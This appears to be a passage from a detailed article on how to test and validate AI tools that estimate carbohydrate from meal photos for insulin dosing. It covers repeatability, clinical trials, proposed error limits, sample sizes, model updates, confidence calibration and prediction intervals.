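Street's repeats all used the same image file. In everyday use, the camera height or the position of the food may change slightly between photos of the same meal. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, 2026) separated the effect of such changes from the model's own randomness.

The researchers collected 20 pairs of photos, each pair showing the same physical meal. Ten pairs differed in camera viewpoint and the other ten in the arrangement of the dishes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each received every photo 60 times, in separate requests with the randomness turned down, and estimated energy, carbohydrate, protein, fat, fibre and salt. The only context in the prompt was that the person had eaten the meal in Japan.

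For a pair of photos A and B, the researchers split the disagreement like this:

**average of (answer A − answer B)² = (mean A − mean B)² + variance A + variance B**

On the left, answer A is one answer about photo A, and answer B is one about photo B. Their difference is what a user would notice after photographing the same lunch twice. Squaring it stops positive and negative differences from cancelling and lets the parts on the right add up exactly.

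The first part on the right compares the two averages. Mean A is the model's average estimate for photo A over a very large number of requests, and mean B is the same for photo B. If they differ, the model is responding to the viewpoint or the arrangement, since the food hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues call this between-image variability.

Variance A is the average squared distance of the answers about photo A from mean A, and variance B is the same for photo B. Together they make up the within-photo variability, the part that comes from chance. The formula needs no further term because the requests are independent, meaning a high answer about photo A doesn't make a high answer about photo B any more or less likely.

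Suppose a model's estimates average 60 g for photo A, with a standard deviation of 3 g, and 72 g for photo B, with a standard deviation of 4 g. The formula gives 12² + 3² + 4² = 169, and the square root, 13 g, is the typical difference between one answer from each photo. The change of photo contributes 12 g and chance contributes 5 g, the square root of 3² + 4². These don't add up to 13 g because the formula adds their squares. To compare nutrients measured in different units, Wang and colleagues divided each figure by the meal's average estimate. Here that average is 66 g, so the total variability is about 20%.

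In their data, both models' energy estimates had the smallest relative variation. Carbohydrate and protein estimates varied less than those for fibre and salt, which are hard to judge from a photo. GPT-4o's estimates changed more with a new arrangement than with a new viewpoint, while GPT-5.1's changed strongly with both. Overall, the newer model was less stable. Its estimates for an identical photo varied about as much as GPT-4o's, but they changed more when the photo changed. Submitting the same photo repeatedly, as Street did, would have missed that difference.

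The formula does not include the true carbohydrate content. A model that estimated 28 g every time for both photos of a 40 g sandwich would score zero on every term, indicating perfect stability despite a 12 g error. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about accuracy. Lane and Waki hold shares in a start-up that wants to sell this kind of technology.

### What asking again can repair

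Diabettech advises people to ask the model three to five times and look at the spread of its answers. Each request should start a new conversation, because a model may repeat an earlier answer from the same conversation. An app can do this in the background by sending several requests at once. Wang and colleagues suggest combining several answers per photo, or several photos per meal, but warn that this adds effort, delay and cost.

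Averaging five independent answers divides the standard deviation by the square root of five. On a 60 g meal, Gemini 2.5 Pro's typical standard deviation would fall from 6.6 g to about 3 g. Claude Sonnet 4.6's would fall from 1.4 g to 0.6 g, and no insulin pen can adjust a dose for a difference as small as 0.6 g.

Averaging five answers reduces variation more when each answer comes from a new photo. Suppose other photos of the meal differ from each other about as much as the invented pair above. A single answer to one photo then has a standard deviation of about 9.2 g around the model's average for that meal. Averaging five answers to the same photo reduces this only to 8.6 g, because all five share the effect of that camera angle. Averaging one answer to each of five photos reduces it to 4.1 g. Few people will photograph their dinner five times, but the average from two photos with one request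 each would vary less than the average from two requests about one photo.

One extreme answer can still distort an average. If three requests return 90, 100 and 480 g, the average is 223 g, while the median (the middle value) is 100 g. The median is safer, provided that extreme answers are rare for that particular photo. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed by more than 5 units in 12% of its answers across five photos. If the risk was 12% for each photo, the median of five answers would miss by that much at most about 1.4% of the time. But if all the large errors came from one photo, they would make up about 60% of the answers for that meal. If they were also all in the same direction, the median of five would miss by more than 5 units about 68% of the time, slightly more often than a single answer.

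Repeating a request does not remove bias. Claude's estimate for the cheese sandwich is 28 g after one request or after 510. In Diabettech's *Bolt AI into your loop*, from August 2026, Street accepts that sampling a few times and showing the range works for the paella but not for the sandwich, where the range is narrow and wrong. He considers confident misidentification of the food a risk that engineering cannot eliminate. A wide spread is therefore a good reason to weigh the food or read the label, but a narrow one does not show whether the figure is right. The confidence scores that the models returned with their answers did not show this either.

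Extra camera angles don't necessarily remove bias either. Diabettech's *Why is the cheese sandwich the downfall of AI carb counting* describes a small, informal test in June 2026 of Carbetic, an app that asks for three photos of each meal from different angles. Its five carbohydrate estimates for the same cheese sandwich ranged from about 16 to 22 g. Across all the foods tested, the app underestimated portion weight by 17% on average and carbohydrate by 38.5%, or 17 g. Street blames the difficulty of judging the size of bread, but portion size can't be the whole explanation, because a 17% error in weight would by itself produce a carbohydrate error of only about 17%.

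Asking a different company's model is sometimes a better check than asking the same one again. For the sandwich, a user who saw GPT-5.4's 74 g beside Claude's 28 g would have known that something was wrong. But a user who checked Claude against either Gemini model would have seen matching figures and had no reason to doubt them. The average of all four models, about 39.5 g, was close to the true value only because one large overestimate offset three underestimates, and their median was 28 g.

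### Repeat requests to newer models

*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* includes an October 2026 repeatability test of eight newer models. For 100 of the feeding-trial meals, Xiaomeng Li sent each model the same request three times and measured how much the energy estimates varied.

| Model | Median coefficient of variation per meal | Average difference between two answers, % of true energy |
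|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 sol | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-6 astra | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.6% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-6 luna | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 8.2% | 11.4% |

For a 622 kcal meal, the median in that trial, two answers from the same model would differ by about 40 to 75 kcal, which matters little for a food diary.

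Gemini and GPT varied less in Li's test than in Street's, and Claude varied more, with Sonnet going from 2.4% to 4.6%, but the tests differed too much to attribute these changes to the models. Li measured energy, which varied less than carbohydrate in the study by Wang and colleagues. Li gave the models photos from before and after the meal and asked what the person had eaten, whereas Street gave them one photo and asked what was on the plate. Li also left the temperature at each company's default, while Street set it close to zero, and that difference alone could make a newer model look less consistent. The meals and prompts differed too.

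Three requests per meal also can't reveal much about rare outliers. If one answer in 200 is wildly wrong, 500 requests for a single photo will probably produce two or three such answers, but three requests will miss them about 98.5% of the time. The few that did appear would barely change a median across 100 meals. Li's results describe ordinary variation in current models, but they don't show whether any of those models could still occasionally give an answer like 484 g.

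They do allow an estimate of how much repeated requests could improve accuracy. On the 100 meals, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average error was about 19.4% of the mean energy eaten. If its errors are roughly bell-shaped, removing all the randomness between requests would lower that only to a little under 19%, because the rest of the error would recur with every request.

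## What clinical validation should show before an app is used for dosing

Clinical validation is evidence that a specific version of a tool is safe for a specific use by a specific group of people. "SNAQ is validated" is too vague to check. A study could test whether version 9 of SNAQ, on an iPhone with a depth sensor, is safe for adults with type 1 diabetes who use automated insulin delivery and adjust the app's figure before dosing. It wouldn't show that the app is safe on phones without the sensor, where it relies on standard portions instead of measuring the food. Piazza and colleagues, who ran the SNAQ trial, warn that glucose results could differ on such phones.

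Software developers use "validation accuracy" to mean how often a model is right on images it did not see in training, which is different from clinical validation. The food classifier by Velombe and colleagues has a validation accuracy of 94.91%, so it chose the right one of 40 food names for about 19 in 20 images. That figure doesn't measure how far off an insulin dose would be when the classifier chooses the wrong name.

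High expert ratings also do not establish that a system is suitable for dosing. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior UK diabetes clinicians scored answers to questions about CGM data without knowing who or what had written them. Answers from a system built on GPT-5.1 averaged 4.37 out of 5, and clinicians' answers averaged 3.58. Guo and colleagues, who designed the system to avoid advice on adjusting medication, write that these results do not establish its suitability for that use.

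Evidence for a dosing tool can be built up in six steps, roughly in order of cost: comparing estimates with weighed meals, repeating requests with varied photos, simulating doses, testing with real users, running a trial that measures glucose, and monitoring the tool after release.

### Weighed meals and varied photos

The first step is to compare the tool's estimates with weighed meals from its users' own cuisines. Developers can take the meals from users' food diaries, so that stews, soups and very large dinners appear as often as people eat them. The choice of food can change the result a lot. Vasiloglou and colleagues found that GoCARB had difficulty with rice, pasta and potatoes, which hold most of the carbohydrate on many plates, and a test with plenty of salad and grilled meat would have hidden that problem.

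iSpy, a Canadian photo app for young people with type 1 diabetes, went through a test of this kind before patients used it. Alfonsi, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Carbohydrate Counting App Using Image Recognition for Youth With Type 1 Diabetes*, required it to come within 10 g of the true net carbohydrate for at least 90% of 200 common foods, and it reached 94.5%. But the team revised the app until it passed on those same foods, so it might have done worse on new ones. The test also included only 31 complex items with two or more components. Low-carbohydrate foods make such a test easier, because an answer of zero is within 10 g for any food that contains less than 10 g.

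Testers also need to decide in advance how to count unusable answers. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* assigned each malformed reply the same relative error as that model's worst readable answer. With two photos, this raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average energy error from 19.3% to 21.8% of the mean. For dosing, reporting unusable answers separately makes more sense because a missing number is usually safer than a wrong one.

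In the second step, testers photograph some of the meals in the set with different phones, lighting, camera angles and food arrangements, then submit each photo several times. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a comparable test for home glucose meters in its 2020 guidance. At each of five glucose levels, at least ten meters measure the same sample at least ten times each, using test strips from at least three manufacturing lots. For a photo tool, testers would vary the phones and camera angles instead of the meters and strips.

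Testing the same photos repeatedly can reveal unstable answers. In the Diabettech test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro once estimated 147 g of carbohydrate for a meal that contained 34 g. Repeated testing still misses problems with foods that aren't in the photos.

### Simulated doses and real users

The third step is to feed the tool's measured errors into a simulator of virtual patients and count the resulting episodes of low blood glucose. This allows testing of errors that would be unethical to test on volunteers, such as an insulin dose 11 units too large.

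The simulated errors have to resemble the real ones. *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management* describes a simulator that originally drew percentage errors at random, whatever the size of the meal. Roversi and colleagues replaced this with a model in which the error depends on the meal, and ran it on 100 virtual patients for a week, 2,100 meals in total. But the random part of their model has the same spread for every meal, while the errors in the Canadian data it was built on varied much more for large meals than for small ones. A simulation of an app would do better to draw from the app's own recorded errors on meals of similar size, including the outliers.

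A simulator can't show whether a person would notice an absurd carbohydrate estimate, or how well its virtual body matches a real one. Researchers can test moderate errors on supervised volunteers, as Gingras and colleagues did with 20 g overestimates. Their participants arrived at 7 a.m. after fasting since midnight, and staff delayed or postponed the test if someone had recently treated low blood glucose or taken a correction dose. These precautions make the result easier to interpret, but they exclude people who have recently taken correction insulin, for whom a surplus bolus is more dangerous.

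The fourth step is to test the tool with its intended users. GoCARB's mean absolute error was 6 g when its researchers tested it on 24 dishes, but Rhyner and colleagues report an error of 12.3 g when people with diabetes used it. The dishes differed, so handling may not explain the whole increase, but developers' own tests are clearly a poor guide to how accurate a tool will be for its users.

The FDA wants at least 350 lay people to test a new glucose meter on themselves. They receive only the draft instructions, with no training or help, and at least 10% of them must never have used a meter. The SNAQ trial was more lenient because it gave participants standardised training first.

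User tests can also change who the tool is for. Alfonsi and colleagues watched 16 children and teenagers work through tasks in iSpy over three rounds and simplified the app after each one. The share of tasks stopped by an error fell from 12% to zero. Children under 10 still had difficulty navigating the app, so the team raised the minimum age from 8 to 10 for the following trial.

### Trials that measured glucose

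The fifth step is a trial that measures hypoglycaemia and time in range while people dose with the tool's help. Three randomised trials of photo apps have measured glucose outcomes. *Carbohydrate Estimation Supported by the GoCARB System* (Bally, Dehais and colleagues, 2017) reported the first, a pilot. The iSpy trial followed in 2020, and the SNAQ trial appears to be the only one from 2025 or 2026.

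| App | Participants and duration | Glucose result | Hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoCARB | 20 adults on pumps with CGMs, one week with the app and one without | Time above 12 mmol/L 15.0% with the app, 18.2% without; time in range 65.9% and 63.2%, no significant difference | Time below 3.5 mmol/L 2.3% with the app, 2.6% without; no significant difference |
| iSpy | 44 people aged 10–17, three months | HbA1c 8.1% with the app, 8.8% without; adjusted difference 0.6 points | Not an outcome |
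| SNAQ | 44 adults on automated insulin delivery, three weeks | Time in range 6.6 points better with the app (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.3) | Time below 3.9 mmol/L 0.2 points lower with the app (0.9 lower to 0.4 higher) |

All three results favour the app, but each has weaknesses. The GoCARB pilot compared nine glucose and insulin outcomes, and only two differed significantly: time above 12 mmol/L and glucose variability. With that many comparisons, one or two can reach significance by chance. Participants had already learned to count carbohydrate, and the app worked only for plated meals.

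In the iSpy trial, HbA1c fell by about 0.35 points with the app and rose by 0.45 points without it, so more than half of the difference between the groups came from the control group getting worse. The control group in the SNAQ trial also got slightly worse. HbA1c reflects average glucose, so it can improve even if a person has more lows.

SNAQ's benefit came mainly after meals, when time in range was 13.4 percentage points higher than in the control group. The benefit disappeared after people stopped using the app. When Piazza and colleagues later made the app optional for three weeks, only 5 of 39 participants opened it.

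None of the participants in the SNAQ trial had severe hypoglycaemia, but 22 people using an app for three weeks adds up to only about 1.3 years of use, so the true rate could still be as high as two severe episodes per person per year. None of the three trials tested a general chatbot, so a person who uses a chatbot's estimates for dosing can't rely on their results.

### Is a randomised trial necessary?

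The main reason to require a trial is that better carbohydrate estimates don't reliably improve glucose. In the type 2 diabetes trial by Ewers and colleagues, the median error in estimating carbohydrate fell by 71% among people who learned to count and by 36% under standard care, but time in range and the other secondary outcomes did not differ. An estimate often doesn't determine a dose in type 2 diabetes, but a trial in type 1 also found no clear benefit. *Comparing the Effectiveness of Different Dietary Educational Approaches for Carbohydrate Counting* reports that after lessons in basic or advanced counting, average HbA1c was within 0.1 points of the standard-care figure. The confidence intervals included differences of up to about half a point.

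The SNAQ trial had the opposite result. Glucose control was better even though participants mostly didn't follow the app's figure. An accuracy test alone could not have predicted this or revealed that 29% of users surveyed felt more worried about hypoglycaemia.

One argument against requiring trials is that they are slow. Participants in the SNAQ trial enrolled in 2023 and the results came out in October 2025. In that time, developers may have replaced a general AI model several times. Trials are also too small to detect changes in severe hypoglycaemia, the harm that matters most. If it normally occurred once per person in ten years, a trial would need to follow about 470 people for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting that an app had doubled the rate.

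Regulators don't always require a clinical trial. The FDA cleared UpDoc, an AI tool for insulin treatment, without a clinical study, and the agency's criteria for glucose meters require accurate readings but not improved glucose in users. But the comparison with meters only holds for tools with similarly small errors, because an outcome trial would find little if every error were too small to change glucose much. It doesn't hold for photo estimators, whose errors are far larger.

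A trial therefore seems necessary when a maker claims that its tool improves glucose control, or when a tool's errors are large but the maker argues that users or pumps compensate for them. Accuracy and user tests could be enough for a tool that meets strict limits on individual errors and only replaces looking food up in a table.

A future trial could also separate the effect of the carbohydrate estimate from the effect of paying attention to the meal. Before the GoCARB pilot, participants practised for two weeks with a version that gave no carbohydrate figure. If the control group used such a version, both groups would photograph their meals but only one would see an estimate.

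### Proposed acceptance criteria

The limits in this table are proposals, not an existing standard. They apply to tools that supply the grams of carbohydrate used to calculate a bolus. The insulin columns use the adult (10 g per unit) and small child (25 g per unit) from the earlier examples.

| Error in one estimate | Adult's dose error | Child's dose error | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 g either way | Up to 1 unit | Up to 0.4 units | More than 90% of meals |
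| More than 20 g too low | Over 2 units short | Over 0.8 units short | Less than 1% of meals |
| More than 20 g too high | Over 2 units too many | Over 0.8 units too many | Less than one a year at three meals a day |
| More than 50 g too high | Over 5 units too many | Over 2 units too many | None in any test, including repeats |

For the first three rows, the 95% confidence bound must meet the limit. A tool that was within 10 g on 91 of 100 meals would fail the first row, because the true share of meals on which it is that accurate could well be below 90%.

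The 10 g and 20 g limits come from the experiments by Smart's group. A 20 g overestimate doesn't always cause a low, so one could reasonably argue that the third row is too strict and should allow two or three such errors a year. The cap on overestimates is still much tighter than the cap on underestimates because overestimates are the more urgent danger.

Some people need tighter limits. The example child's largest safe error is just under 9 g even with a glucose target of 6.7 mmol/L, so a tool for small children would need a first limit at that level.

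The accuracy standards for glucose devices also limit individual errors. Under the FDA guidance for meters, 95% of results should be within 15% of a laboratory value and 99% within 20%. At a true glucose of 220 mg/dL (12.2 mmol/L), a 20% error is 44 mg/dL, which changes the adult's correction dose by about 1 unit, the dose for 10 g of carbohydrate. At that glucose level, the guidance in effect sets a 99% target for keeping the dose error within about 1 unit, compared with 90% in the proposed first row.

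The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets the rules for CGMs that can send readings to insulin pumps. It allows moderate errors more often than the meter guidance does. For readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, the lower confidence bound on the share within 15% must exceed 70%. For readings above 180 mg/dL, more than 99% must be within 40%. A 40% error at 220 mg/dL changes the adult's dose by about 2 units, the equivalent of 20 g of carbohydrate. The third row is roughly ten times stricter than this 99% requirement. One reason is that a CGM produces a new reading every few minutes, which may expose an isolated false one, whereas a carbohydrate estimate usually comes once per meal.

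The CGM rule also bans the most dangerous errors. In the clinical study, no CGM reading may be above 180 mg/dL when blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL, because the person might take insulin while already hypoglycaemic. The fourth row is based on this requirement.

Judging by the results so far, photo-only tools would fail. NutriDish was within 10 g on 81% of items and ChatGPT-5 on 69%. ChatGPT-5.0 would pass the first row when given typed weights, with 122 of 124 meals within 10 g, but supplying those weights is the hardest part, and the user has to do it. Many people would also miss these limits unaided, which is a fair objection to banning every tool that misses one. An exception in the FDA guidance could serve as a model. It allows a meter to miss the accuracy criteria if its other features or the setting where people use it provide compensating benefits. For a photo tool, use with a pump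 that caps each bolus might provide such a benefit.

### How many meals a test needs

A tool that makes no error above 20 g in 300 weighed meals could still have a true rate of such errors of about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 meals would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who photographs three meals a day, or 1,095 a year, could therefore still have about 11 of these errors annually.

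The general rule is:

**error-free meals needed ≈ 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate**

To limit errors to one a year, the highest acceptable rate is 1 in 1,095 meals, and the test needs about 3,300 meals without an error. For the proposed third row, only overestimates count as errors. If one error occurs, the test needs about 5,200 meals, and if four occur, it needs about 10,000.

A larger test is less likely to fail a good tool. A tool that makes one large overestimate every three years, on average, would have only about a 37% chance of getting through 3,300 meals without one. It would have about an 80% chance of passing a 10,000-meal test that allows four.

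The 3,300 meals have to be different. Photographing 330 meals ten times each gives far less information, because a tool that misjudges one lasagne will probably misjudge it again. Meals from the same person or kitchen also resemble each other. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* accounted for this in its study of 802 meals by grouping meals by participant when calculating confidence intervals. Even a tool that made no large overestimates in 802 fully independent meals could make about four a year.

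Few research groups can weigh 3,300 meals for one app, but several developers could share a bank of weighed and photographed meals, as long as the photos stay out of the models' training data. Regulators have the same problem with glucose meters, because a study of 350 people can't rule out a rare failure. The FDA therefore asks makers to justify every meter result that is more than 20% off and to explain why such errors would be safe across billions of tests.

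### Children, pregnancy and unfamiliar food

A good overall result can hide a bad one for a particular group. Suppose a test of 3,300 meals includes 165 West African dishes, and the tool makes no large overestimates on them. For someone who eats mainly that food, those 165 meals are the relevant evidence, and they can't rule out about 20 large overestimates a year.

Unfamiliar cuisines can also lead a model to underestimate carbohydrate. Pounded yam looks like mashed potato, but on ordinary food-table values 300 g of boiled yam has about 80 g of carbohydrate and 300 g of mashed potato about 50 g. A model that misidentified the yam as potato would leave the example adult 3 units short. In *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical decision support systems to assist healthcare professionals*, a consensus report for the European Diabetes Forum, Bajramagic, Battelino and colleagues (2025) caution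 that what works in the United States or Europe may have little or no value in low- and middle-income countries.

Mixed dishes need their own result too, because testers often leave them out. GoCARB, for example, assumed a single round dish on which no food covered another. A maker who can't show good results on curries or casseroles could exclude them from the stated use and have the app give no number for them. Similarly, the FDA guidance recommends that if a meter is unreliable at very low glucose, its maker raise the lower end of the claimed measuring range to a level where the meter is accurate enough.

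The same error in grams can shift a child's glucose further than an adult's, and the person taking the photo is often a parent. The FDA rule for CGMs requires data showing similar accuracy in children and adults, or a justification for not collecting such data. The GoCARB pilot and the SNAQ trial included no children, and the youngest participants in the iSpy trial were 10, so none of these trials covered toddlers, who can have some of the narrowest margins for error and may not finish their meals.

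The SNAQ trial also excluded women who were pregnant or breastfeeding. The usual glucose range in pregnancy is 3.5 to 7.8 mmol/L. If the example adult aims for 5.6 mmol/L, underestimating carbohydrate by about 9 g is enough to leave her above the pregnancy range, compared with about 18 g for the ordinary range. Her insulin needs also change during pregnancy, so results from other adults don't necessarily apply to her.

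### When the model changes

In a validation claim, an app's version includes everything that can change its estimates: the AI model, the prompt, the model's settings, the image processing and the food database. Changing the prompt alone can affect accuracy. *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* reports that Claude Opus 5.5's average energy error from the same single photos was 30.1% of the mean with a simple prompt and 22.9% with a structured prompt, which led the model to subtract expected leftovers.

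An app that uses a general model over the internet can change without its developer doing anything. If the AI company replaces the model but keeps its name, the earlier tests were done on software that users no longer have. The new version may be better on average, but only testing can show whether it is. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that when the photo of a meal changed, GPT-5.1's answers varied more than those of the older GPT-4o.

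An update that makes an app more accurate can be dangerous for existing users. If a clinician has adjusted someone's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio to compensate for an app that underestimates carbohydrates by 20%, an unannounced update that corrects the estimates will make every mealtime dose 25% too large.

Researchers also have trouble keeping track of versions. Zagaroli and colleagues used the chatbots' public web pages and identified each model by the name on the screen. When they had several answers for a meal, they kept the one from their last session, which used the most recent version. The SNAQ trial used versions 8 and 9 of the app and combined the results.

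Developers can reduce this problem through version pinning, which means requesting a fixed, dated release of the model instead of a name that the AI company can point to a newer release. The app records which release produced each estimate, along with the prompt and database versions. AI companies eventually retire old releases, so the developer also needs to test a replacement before the pinned release is retired. Chatbot websites usually don't give ordinary users comparable control.

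Retesting takes much less work than the first test because the developer already has photos of the weighed meals. The developer sends the same photos to the old and new versions, compares the errors meal by meal, and examines every new overestimate above 20 g. The developer also needs to rerun the repeatability tests and simulations. If typical estimates have shifted, users need a warning before the switch, and some may need a new insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio. A new user test makes sense if the screens or instructions change. A new trial may be unnecessary when the errors are no larger and of the same kind, although this is harder to judge for SNAQ because its benefit didn't seem to come from the carbohydrate estimate itself.

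Developers should keep some test photos private and regularly replace part of the set. Otherwise, a new model's training data may include the test meals, and its score would overstate its accuracy.

### Monitoring after release

The sixth step is to look for problems that earlier tests were too small or too artificial to find. Bajramagic and colleagues describe concern that current regulatory processes are inadequate for AI systems whose performance drifts from what their makers originally demonstrated. A simple safeguard is to send the same hundred stored photos to the live app every week. A sudden shift in the answers would reveal a change, even if the AI company never announced it.

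The number of meals is an advantage at this stage. Ten thousand users who photograph three meals a day produce 30,000 estimates daily. Across those users, a tool that only just met the proposed limit of one large overestimate per person a year would make about 27 large overestimates a day. But the developer wouldn't see most of them, because users rarely know what their meal contained. A low after dinner could come from a bad estimate, an evening run or too much background insulin. People who stop using an app after a frightening low also disappear from the developer's data.

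Some users could supply the missing reference values. If 500 volunteers each weighed one meal a week and photographed it as usual, the developer would have 26,000 checked estimates after a year, nearly eight times the 3,300 needed before release.

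## Telling the user how wrong the estimate may be

A developer that has tested an app on thousands of weighed meals knows roughly how far off its estimates can be. The person about to dose often sees only a single figure, such as 45 g. An app can add four kinds of information about its likely error:

| What the app shows | Example | What it tells the person about this meal |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "Estimates may be inaccurate" | Nothing, because the wording is the same for plain rice and a stew |
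| Average accuracy claim | "Average error 9 g" | The typical error, if the meal resembles the ones in the test |
| Confidence score | "Confidence 85%" | Very little, unless the maker defines what is 85% likely and has checked it |
| Prediction interval | "45 g, probably 30 to 65 g" | The lowest and highest amounts to plan for, if the maker has checked the range |

Only the interval converts directly into doses. An average accuracy claim can help someone choose an app, but it stays the same from meal to meal. *Personalized glucose forecasting for type 2 diabetes using data assimilation* similarly points out that a fixed error figure for glucose forecasts conveys the average uncertainty but not the extremes a particular meal might cause.

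### Confidence scores and calibration

Confidence scores are calibrated if events scored at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Suppose an app labels 100 estimates "80% likely to be within 10 g". If 80 of them are, the label is calibrated, and if only 60 are, the app is overconfident. To test calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. *VL-Calibration* (2026), a paper on training image-reading models to state their confidence more accurately, uses ten such groups.

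A calibrated confidence score can still be no help in deciding which meals to weigh. Suppose two apps are each within 10 g on 150 of 200 meals. The first reports 75% confidence for every meal. The second reports 90% for 100 meals and gets 90 right, then reports 60% for the other 100 and gets 60 right. Both are calibrated, but only the second shows the user which estimates are more likely to be wrong.

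The models in Street's repeatability study had no such ability. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 1 for each food item, and Diabettech reports the correlation between these scores and accuracy, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | −0.17 |
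| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | −0.14 |

Even a correlation of −0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation. When Claude's confidence score was above 0.85, its average error was 17.3 g, compared with 9.1 g when the score was lower. Only nine photos had a reference value, so one or two foods could have made the error larger at higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 86% of food items a score above 0.9, which leaves little room to distinguish good estimates from bad ones.

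A vague question might explain some of this, but the problem persisted in a larger test that asked a precise one. In *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets*, a University of Louisville study, Lian (2026) asked the model Qwen3-VL-32B for the probability that its estimate of total food weight was within 50 g of the true weight.

| Photos | Average stated probability | Share actually within 50 g |
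|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria plates | 74.5% | 60.8% |
| Studio photos of standard portions | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Single whole foods | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Central Asian foods and meal trays | 73.6% | 19.4% |

Subtracting 15 points would roughly correct the first two rows, but the last row is off by 54 points. Within each set of photos, the stated probability separated good estimates from bad ones about as well as chance would.

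Training can improve confidence scores. In *From Critic to Confidence*, Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to estimate carbohydrate from typed meal descriptions. The models earned more reward for smaller errors, and a separate network, the critic, learned to predict that reward. Its prediction served as the confidence score. In one version, an error of 7.5 g earned about 75% of the maximum reward and an error of 30 g about 1%. The critic's scores ranked answers by error better than the models' stated confidence did.

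The training method with the smallest average error, 9.5 g for the larger model, produced confidence scores that were a poor guide to the size of its errors. The critic method with the bell-shaped reward had a larger average error, 10.4 g, but could be the better choice for dosing because the app could use its confidence scores to withhold the estimates most likely to be wrong. However, a developer who rents a general model over the internet usually can't retrain it this way.

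Training a model to state its confidence in words can make its scores match average accuracy better while they still respond little to the reasoning behind a particular answer. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested how stated confidence responded when parts of a model's written reasoning changed. Confidence in what the model saw stayed almost the same in about 64 to 73% of cases, and in 70 to 79% after VL-Calibration training.

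### From weighed meals to a prediction interval

Conformal prediction is a method for turning a tool's past errors into an interval with known coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. It needs only the tool's answers, so it also works with a rented model. For 90% coverage, a developer could proceed like this:

1. Fix the app's version and run it on 199 weighed meals that played no part in building it.
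2. For each meal, divide the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. An estimate of 60 g for a 50 g meal gives 1.2, and so does 50 g for a 60 g meal.
3. Sort the 199 ratios and take the 180th smallest. Suppose it is 1.45.
4. Divide and multiply each new estimate by 1.45. An estimate of 45 g gets a range of 31 to 65 g, which the app could show as 30 to 65 g.
5. Check on further weighed meals that about 90% of the true values fall inside their ranges.

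The position in step 3 is found by adding one to the number of meals and taking 90% of the total, rounded up if necessary. *ConRad* (2026), which applies the method to measurements from medical scans, gives this rule. It works because a new meal from the same mix as the 199 is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking. In 180 of those places, its ratio is no larger than 1.45, so the true value lies inside the range. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. Foods with almost no carbohydrate need a margin in grams instead, because ratios are unreliable near zero.

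The 90% coverage is an average over meals and over possible sets of test meals, as *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) explains. With 199 meals, the real coverage could be anywhere from about 86% to 94%, depending on which meals happened to be selected. Coverage can also differ between foods. In a set of 80 simple meals and 20 mixed dishes, if the ranges contain the true value for 78 of the simple meals and 12 of the mixed dishes, coverage is 90% overall but only 60% for mixed dishes. A separate cut-off for mixed dishes would correct this, but it would require weighing more of them.

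### New foods, new cameras and new models

The calculation fails when new meals differ from the ones used to set the cut-off. Lian trained a dedicated model on 2,253 weighed cafeteria dishes and gave each weight estimate a 90% interval, from the estimate divided by 1.35 to the estimate multiplied by 1.35. The procedure resembles conformal prediction but lacks its formal guarantee.

| Photos | Intervals containing the true weight | Typical width |
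|---|---|---|
| Cafeteria plates | 89.8% | 101 g |
| Studio photos of standard portions | 32.1% | 58 g |
| Single whole foods | 49.3% | 71 g |
| Central Asian foods and meal trays | 0.9% | 28 g |

The intervals were narrowest for the trays, where they were most wrong. The model estimated the trays' weight at about a seventh of the true value, and multiplying a small estimate by 1.35 gives a narrow range, which a user would have mistaken for precision.

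White rice in the studio photos was estimated at 0.36 times its true weight. With the same error on 200 g of cooked rice containing 56 g of carbohydrate, the app would show about 20 g of carbohydrate, with a range of 15 to 27 g. At 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, a dose based on even the top of that range would be almost 3 units too low.

Lian then trained a larger model on cafeteria and studio photos and set its intervals using both. Coverage on new studio photos rose to 88.7%, but the typical interval widened from 58 to 156 g. On the trays, which were not used to set the intervals, coverage was still only 7%.

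Typed descriptions have the same problem. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained the larger model on English descriptions with the bell-shaped reward. When they tested it on foods described in five other languages, its estimates were off by 24.3 g on average, more than twice its error in English.

Changing the model also invalidates the cut-off, so retesting after an update has to include calculating a new one. Otherwise the app will keep showing ranges based on the old model's errors. Coverage also depends on which meals a user photographs, so someone who reads labels whenever possible and photographs only restaurant stews will get lower coverage than the app's overall figure suggests.

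### Why repeated answers don't give this interval

Asking a model the same question many times also produces a range, and Wang and colleagues call theirs a 95% prediction interval. That interval shows where the model's next answer is likely to fall, not how much carbohydrate the meal actually contains.

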